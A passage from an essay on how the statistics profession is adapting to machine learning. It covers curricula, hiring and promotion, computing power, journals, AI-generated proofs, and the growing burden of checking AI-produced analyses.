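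Watermarking only partly supports this warning. Aaronson's test was rigorous from the start, because its rate of false accusations was known exactly. Statisticians added power, meaning a better chance of detecting watermarked text. They weren't especially late either. Li and colleagues finished their paper in March 2024, seven months after Aaronson's talk on the scheme at Berkeley, though the *Annals of Statistics* did not publish it until 2025. A company can adopt their score without changing its model, because only the person checking the text uses it.

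Su's worry applies much better to the reward formula. Developers build the formula's assumption about human preferences into a model during training, so correcting that assumption later means retraining the model.

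## What statisticians would have to change

The advice that leading statisticians give their field about machine learning has changed little since 2018. That year, the report by He and colleagues on a workshop for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) concluded that statistics would either flourish by leading data science or "decline and become irrelevant". *Statistics and AI* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, 2025) summarises a three-hour online discussion of research, publishing and education that about 1,000 people joined in March 2024. A town hall at the Joint Statistical Meetings followed that August. In February 2026 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, set out its plans for the field up to 2035 and beyond in *Frontiers of Statistics in Science and Engineering* (Ensor, Waller and colleagues, 2026).

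Some of the same people keep making these calls. Dan Nettleton, Rebecca Nugent, Abel Rodriguez and Tian Zheng attended the 2018 workshop and took part in the town hall, and Zheng also sat on the National Academies committee. This shows that a group of senior statisticians has been persistent, but it is little evidence of what departments have done. To judge that, we need to know what an outsider could observe if a department, journal or funder had followed the advice.

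### A deep-learning course for everyone

At the town hall, which Donoho and colleagues recorded, Bhramar Mukherjee said that everyone should take at least an introductory course in deep learning and know what transformers are, as well as autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress data and rebuild it. Mukherjee also wanted the mathematics behind AI to move from occasional special courses into the core. A department's list of required courses shows whether it has made that change. A harder test is whether each student has trained a network and worked out why it failed.

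The main obstacle is time. Hongtu Zhu, a biostatistician at the University of North Carolina, told Amstat News (2024), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, that the curriculum was mostly 30 or 40 years old. Nettleton, of Iowa State University, doubted that doctoral students would get any more years of training, and proposed making the shared core smaller so that statisticians could differ more in what they know. Nettleton compared the profession to Breiman's random forest, which predicts better than a single tree because its trees differ.

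Just as each tree in a forest is slightly worse on its own, a statistician trained on a smaller core will lack some knowledge that colleagues now take for granted, so the profession gains only if specialists work together. Nettleton's proposal also conflicts with Mukherjee's unless a department drops more from the core than it adds.

Eric Xing told the town hall to decide what to remove from the curriculum before deciding what to add, and suggested comparing what departments teach with what graduates use at work. Twenty university teachers of statistics and quantitative methods, most of them from Harvard, discussed the same problem in June 2026. Their organiser, who blogs as tedsvo, reports in *Notes from a Convening on Teaching Statistics* that those discussing the curriculum broadly agreed to cut hand calculation of standard errors, lessons on the syntax of programming languages and what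 one called "19 kinds of t-tests". They were thinking of students who will not become statisticians, and a doctoral programme might have good reasons to keep teaching students to calculate standard errors by hand.

Departments also need staff who can teach the new material. Alexander, Gaskell and Davies, of the University of Glasgow, discuss this problem in *Reflections on the Future of Statistics Education in a Technological Era* (2026). Many statistics teachers learned to program in R, which statisticians developed, while the main deep learning tools use Python. The three suggest teaching R first and adding Python later, with notes that let students switch each example between the two languages. Students can use free cloud services to try out graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks. Departments can add machine learning to existing courses where it fits or give it a course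 of its own. Alexander and colleagues think the amount of deep learning taught will often depend on whether staff know it. Xuming He and colleagues had made much the same point seven years earlier, when they called most existing faculty "ill-prepared to lead the way".

Alexander and colleagues report that some statistics programmes now include Python, databases and machine learning, but don't say how many. The National Academies committee wants funding agencies to set up a continuing evaluation of graduate education in statistics, which could supply that number.

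### Credit for collecting and labelling data

Mukherjee repeated a common complaint in data science, that everybody wants to work on models and nobody wants to work on data. Xihong Lin gave ImageNet as an example of what data work can achieve. Fei-Fei Li began it in 2006 as an assistant professor, when most researchers were working on methods, and it grew to more than 10 million hand-labelled images. Lin thought Li showed great courage in starting such a project at that stage of her career.

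Lin's own group spent five years annotating about 9 billion possible variants of the human genome with what is known about their function. Researchers can now add these annotations to the more than a billion variants in UK Biobank, a British health database, for less than $25. The work led to two papers in *Nature Genetics*, for which a promotion committee that counted only papers in statistics journals would have given Lin no credit.

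Xing was less sure about labelling. Language models learn mostly from raw text, and Xing argued that cleaning and labelling can introduce the analyst's own bias, and that collecting more data might work better. This fairly describes how a model learns to predict the next word, but it doesn't help with measuring the result. The hospital that used a language model to label 20,000 letters could correct its estimate only because a nurse had carefully labelled 200.

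Some statisticians do run large data projects. Mukherjee mentioned the University of Michigan's biobank, which a biostatistician started and led. *From Asymptotics to Action* (2025), from the National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS), summarises an online discussion in which Tianxi Cai of Harvard described leading a consortium that studied COVID across 300 hospitals in seven countries. But these are established researchers, and the proposal is meant for people at the start of their careers. A department would show that it had accepted the proposal by promoting a junior member mainly for a dataset.

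### Who gets hired

Rodriguez told the town hall that doctoral students learn, often without being told, to regard academic careers as the most prestigious, and that academic hiring strongly favours people who develop methods. Rodriguez asked the audience to consider whom their departments had interviewed in the last search. Interview lists are good evidence of hiring preferences, because a department can praise applied work in a strategy document without ever shortlisting an applied statistician.

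Mukherjee proposed recruiting faculty and staff with engineering backgrounds and giving full-time data scientists a proper career path. Universities are mostly organised around professors and students, and have few permanent posts for people who build and maintain software. Mukherjee wanted every department to have staff who develop software packages and advise students on AI.

He and colleagues asked universities to judge candidates for promotion by their influence on other fields and the software they build, and called the emphasis on the number of papers harmful. *Overview of Statistics as a Scientific Discipline*, a guide for deans and promotion committees, advises that a statistician's excellent research can include publications in other sciences' journals. Case studies in the National Academies' *Rethinking Researcher Assessment and Incentives at U.S. Academic Institutions* (2026) describe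 universities that are trying out or have adopted broader criteria, though not for statisticians in particular. But deans and committees can ignore the guide, and most of them built their careers under the old criteria.

Yale, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Texas at Austin had all adopted the name "statistics and data science" by 2019. David Donoho objected that a new name is not enough, and his concern went beyond departments. He thinks that statistics, like mathematics, belongs to an age of books and sustained reading that smartphones have ended for most people. He compared R. A. Fisher to Mick Jagger sitting unnoticed at the Olympics while the younger people around him look at their phones. Donoho gives no evidence for this feeling about a generation, but new courses may not work if they assume the old habits of study.

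Changing nothing also has risks, because a university can close its statistics department even though nearly every science uses statistics. In December 2025 the University of Nebraska–Lincoln decided to eliminate its statistics department and three others, according to a notice that NISS passed on to its readers. One closure does not establish a trend, and machine learning may have had nothing to do with it.

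### Computing power and access to models

A rough calculation shows how much more computing power a company can have than a university department. Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of text took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, or roughly six per parameter for every token. A fast graphics processor can sustain about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A department with eight of them would need two and a half years to train the model, while a company with 20,000 could do it in about nine hours if the processors worked together without waste. Xing urged statisticians to think in terms of 10²⁴ operations, which would take the department about eight years.

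Mukherjee's answer was to form partnerships with the national laboratories that run supercomputers, and to seek posts in university leadership, which decides on much larger investments than a department can make. Mukherjee had held such a post at Michigan. Some statisticians also work on large-scale computing directly. Abdulah, Salvaña and colleagues (2025) review the subject in *High-Performance Statistical Computing (HPSC)*, and most of them work at a well-equipped university in Saudi Arabia.

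Statisticians need this much computing power only for some questions. Paired error bars, corrections for a model's labelling mistakes and the theory of watermarks all took very little. AI companies plan small training runs to predict the result of a large one, which is close to the experimental design that statisticians have practised for a century. But on a small budget statisticians cannot test a new training method at full size or find out how the largest models behave during training.

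Access to models is a separate problem, and money would not solve it. Anyone can query ChatGPT, but outsiders cannot see the text it learned from, so they can't say which groups of people that text over-represents. Xing helped build K2, a language model with 65 billion parameters whose training data and code are public. Statisticians could already study how training data affects a model like this, although the results might not carry over to stronger ones.

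In medical research, according to Lin, researchers can no longer download UK Biobank's data and have to analyse it on a secure cloud platform. A company could in principle let outsiders study its training text in the same way, without giving them a copy. Ji-Hyun Lee, then president of the American Statistical Association, wrote in Amstat News' *Navigating Challenges, Embracing AI, and Shaping the Future* (2025) that the association had sent the US government five recommendations for its AI plan, none of which would oblige a company to show anyone its data. They include voluntary guidelines on quality, standard benchmarks, and encouraging openness about data and about how developers check their models.

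### Journals, meetings and money

Zhu also wanted statisticians to review papers faster and make their own papers more acceptable to data scientists and practitioners. The publishing panel in the 2024 online discussion called for a more streamlined process, with more weight on workflows and data quality. A journal could show its progress by publishing its median days to a decision, as the INFORMS data-science journal does.

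The clearest changes so far are a new journal and a new yearly meeting. In August 2025 the American Statistical Association launched *ASA Discoveries*, an open-access journal meant to connect statistics, data science and AI, according to Amstat News' *Future of Statistics*. The same month, Tony Cai announced that the Institute of Mathematical Statistics had started a yearly meeting, Frontiers in Statistical Machine Learning, which he hopes will bring the two fields together. It is held just after a conference for new researchers and just before the Joint Statistical Meetings, so young statisticians can attend all three. This timing suits statisticians but gives machine-learning researchers less reason to come. Speaker lists over the next few years will show whether they do.

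How much of this happens may depend on funding. The National Academies committee put AI first among the eight items in its plan for carrying out its recommendations, and reform of departments and journals fifth. It asked federal agencies to fund centres that bring statistical thinking into AI research, to give applicants explicit guidance on statistical rigour, and to include statisticians among the reviewers of AI proposals. It also asked for a survey of how many statisticians work in the government's AI research institutes, which suggests that no such count exists.

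The committee held 34 meetings and heard 49 experts, so it had plenty of information. But most of its members were statisticians, and specialists seldom conclude that their field needs less money. The National Academies' *Frontiers of Statistics in Science and Engineering* page lists the NSF, the National Institutes of Health and the National Security Agency as sponsors, so the agencies being asked for money had at least requested the advice. Lee's column described funding in 2025 as under pressure, with students and young researchers facing growing difficulties. Xing advised statisticians to imagine themselves as the funder and ask why anyone should put $10 million into their project rather than another.

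### When a machine can write the theory paper

The calls for faster journals date from a time when a new theorem usually took a person weeks or months. In a 2026 column for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, Po-Ling Loh, a professor at Cambridge's Statistical Laboratory, described how quickly AI changed this. In February, GPT-5.3 helped her prove a minor result that might have taken her a week alone, though it mistook a convex function for a concave one. By May, she reported, GPT-5.5 made it very easy to generate new, rigorous and mathematically sophisticated papers within days. By July, GPT-5.6 had cut this to hours or even minutes.

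Loh gives no count of such papers, but she has little reason to exaggerate. She loves theory, and the change threatens her own students' careers. Ken Ono, a number theorist who heads a committee on the future of mathematics, told her that research in theoretical mathematics would shrink to a small fraction of its current size within three to five years. He advised exposing doctoral students to other fields. In late July, Loh led a discussion of AI at a small statistics workshop in the Black Forest. Nearly everyone there used AI often and most called themselves optimists, but nobody had a plan. They thought someone higher up should act, though Loh pointed out that there were influential statisticians in the room.

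A theorem is just as true and useful when a machine proves it, but it has lost value as evidence about its author. Departments could count papers in the *Annals of Statistics* because each one showed months of skilled work, which is no longer true if a program can produce a comparable proof in an afternoon. In 2019, Xuming He and colleagues called the emphasis on paper counts harmful. Committees could ignore them then, but it will be much harder to keep counting papers that take almost no work to produce.

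Loh wants to remove speed and competition from journal publishing altogether. Under her proposal, a journal would consider only papers by a sizeable group of experts in a subfield, who would submit once they agreed that they had an important new result. Researchers from another area would review each paper lightly, mainly to judge its significance. Newcomers could post ideas publicly to attract collaborators. Hiring committees would rely more on letters from senior researchers, and authors might have to state what each of them did.

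This would reduce the number of papers, but it would give established groups a lot of power. The people who know the subject best would all be authors, so a shared mistake could get past a light review by outsiders. Letters also favour students whose supervisors are well known. Loh calls her plan imperfect and asks for amendments. Statistics journals have yet to agree on anything simpler. The American Statistical Association announced a 2026 panel of editors to discuss, among other things, whether journals should adopt a common policy on AI-assisted papers.

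AI also removes some of the obstacles described above. A statistician who knows only R can ask an AI agent to write the Python, and a lecturer can use one to prepare examples for a new course, as Alexander and colleagues suggest. Statisticians therefore need less programming skill to engage with machine learning than they did when Rodriguez complained at the town hall that statistics students seldom learned basic software tools. But people still have to know what to ask for and whether the answer is right.

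### More analyses than anyone can check

The organiser of the June 2026 meeting showed the other teachers how Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, handled a problem set from a causal inference course. Within minutes it had finished the assignment, tested whether the results held up under other reasonable choices, tried a newer method for estimating the effect, discussed the weaknesses of each stage and made slides. It had made many defensible decisions, probably more than the teacher noticed, and some differed from the teacher's. tedsvo used no statistical judgement, and thought that students taught by the current methods couldn't tell whether the work was good.

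At the same meeting, the Yale economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham showed an agent preparing a messy government dataset in 15 minutes, a job that would normally take a day. He warned that each task completed this way leaves more output for someone to check. Sosa and Betancourt similarly argue that, across statistics, AI reduces the effort of producing an analysis faster than the effort of validating it.

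Twenty independent analyses of a useless drug would already produce a chance finding more often than not. With 100, they calculate, the probability is 99.4%. Their more general result concerns the size of the error. Suppose each analysis produces an unbiased estimate with a typical error of σ (technically, its errors must be no more prone to extremes than a bell curve's). If an analyst picks one estimate to report after seeing the data, the average bias of the reported number is at most

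σ√(2I)

where I is the mutual information between the choice and the data, a measure of how much the choice reveals about them. An analyst who chose in advance has I = 0, and there is no bias. An analyst choosing among m analyses can have I no larger than ln m, so the limit is about 3.0σ for 100 analyses and 4.3σ for 10,000.

These are worst cases. If the 100 estimates are independent and normally distributed around the same true value, the largest will be about 2.5σ too high on average. Analyses of the same data usually agree more closely than independent estimates would. With a correlation of 0.8 between any two, the excess falls to about 1.1σ, which is still more than a standard error, and the usual confidence interval would not account for it.

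Sosa and Betancourt propose a short record to accompany any analysis with serious consequences. It would state the question and the population, where the data came from, the assumptions, which sources of uncertainty the analysis leaves out, and who is responsible. It would also describe the sequence of choices that led to the reported result. AI makes these choices easier to record in one way, because software can log every analysis an agent tries, while people forget what they tried. But a researcher could run the agent in ten separate sessions and submit only the log of the best one. The record would therefore work best alongside a plan registered before the analysis.

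Teachers disagree about how to train people to do the checking. After the June meeting, 18 faculty members answered a set of questions with no neutral option. They split nine to nine both on whether judgement can form without much hands-on practice and on whether to teach coding to people who will never code professionally. Eleven of the 18 thought students could learn to read code without ever writing it. These volunteers do not represent the profession, but the even splits reflect a lack of evidence, since nobody has yet seen how graduates who never coded or calculated anything turn out.

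Demand for checking may be a bigger problem than supply. *Statistical Leadership of What?* (2026) warns that many organisations have never wanted statistical discipline, because it slows down decisions, and that AI may give them what they had hoped for, "a very able calculator that does not complain". It adds that the benefits of careful work often appear later and somewhere else. A manager who doesn't consult a statistician saves a week now, but a resulting error may harm a patient or another department next year.

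Regulators might ask for checks if the people commissioning analyses won't. The Royal Statistical Society, Britain's professional body for statisticians, has argued this in "AI Regulation Needs Statistics", which Flynn (2026) reports in *Royal Statistical Society AI task force says*. The society and the British government's statistical service have also consulted their members on what training future statisticians will need (Royal Statistical Society, *The Future Statistician consultation summary*).

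### What the field could lose

Nettleton, who wanted a broader profession, also said that statisticians must remain experts in older subjects such as experimental design. Scientists produce small experimental datasets every day, and neural networks have never been useful for much of this work.

Plant breeding is a good example. Tanaka (2026), in *Decision-Making with Statistics and Data Science in the Age of AI*, describes a South Australian trial of 107 varieties of wheat on 330 plots, about three plots for each. Breeders analyse such trials with a mixed model, a data model that treats the varieties' true yields as random draws from a common distribution and allows for good and bad patches of the field. Suppose the true yields vary with variance 1, and the noise in each plot has variance 3. The average of three plots has a noise variance of 1, so the best prediction of a variety's true lead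 over the average is half its observed lead, the same shrinkage as in the four-patient drug trial. With 107 varieties, a breeder can estimate the spread of true yields from the trial itself, whereas the analyst of the drug trial had to supply the expected spread of the effects.

Tanaka also cites a 2022 contest in which 30 teams predicted the next season's maize yields for 548 hybrids at 26 sites. Eight of the ten teams that best ordered the hybrids within each site used a mixed model. That measure suits a breeder choosing what to plant, but the contest itself ranked teams by the size of their errors, and only six of those ten were in its top ten. Even the best team's predictions had a correlation of only 0.36 with the yields within a site. Some of the leading teams also combined several kinds of model. The contest is good evidence that mixed models remain useful for small, structured data,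 but it would be a weak argument for ignoring machine learning.

In *If Statistics Must Die … Let It Go Out with All Its Styles*, the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2025) worries that statistics could lose more than its methods. He writes that fitting models is the most familiar of the discipline's several styles, but that it also provides ways to make decisions and reach consensus. A department that hired only people who could compete with machine-learning engineers at modelling would keep only the style in which statisticians have the least advantage.

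Alexander and colleagues would avoid this by matching the amount of machine learning taught to the jobs that graduates take. Students heading for clinical trials would learn a little, with more emphasis on when not to use it, and students heading for data science would learn a lot. This fits Nettleton's smaller core. A large department could teach both groups, but a small one may have to choose between them.
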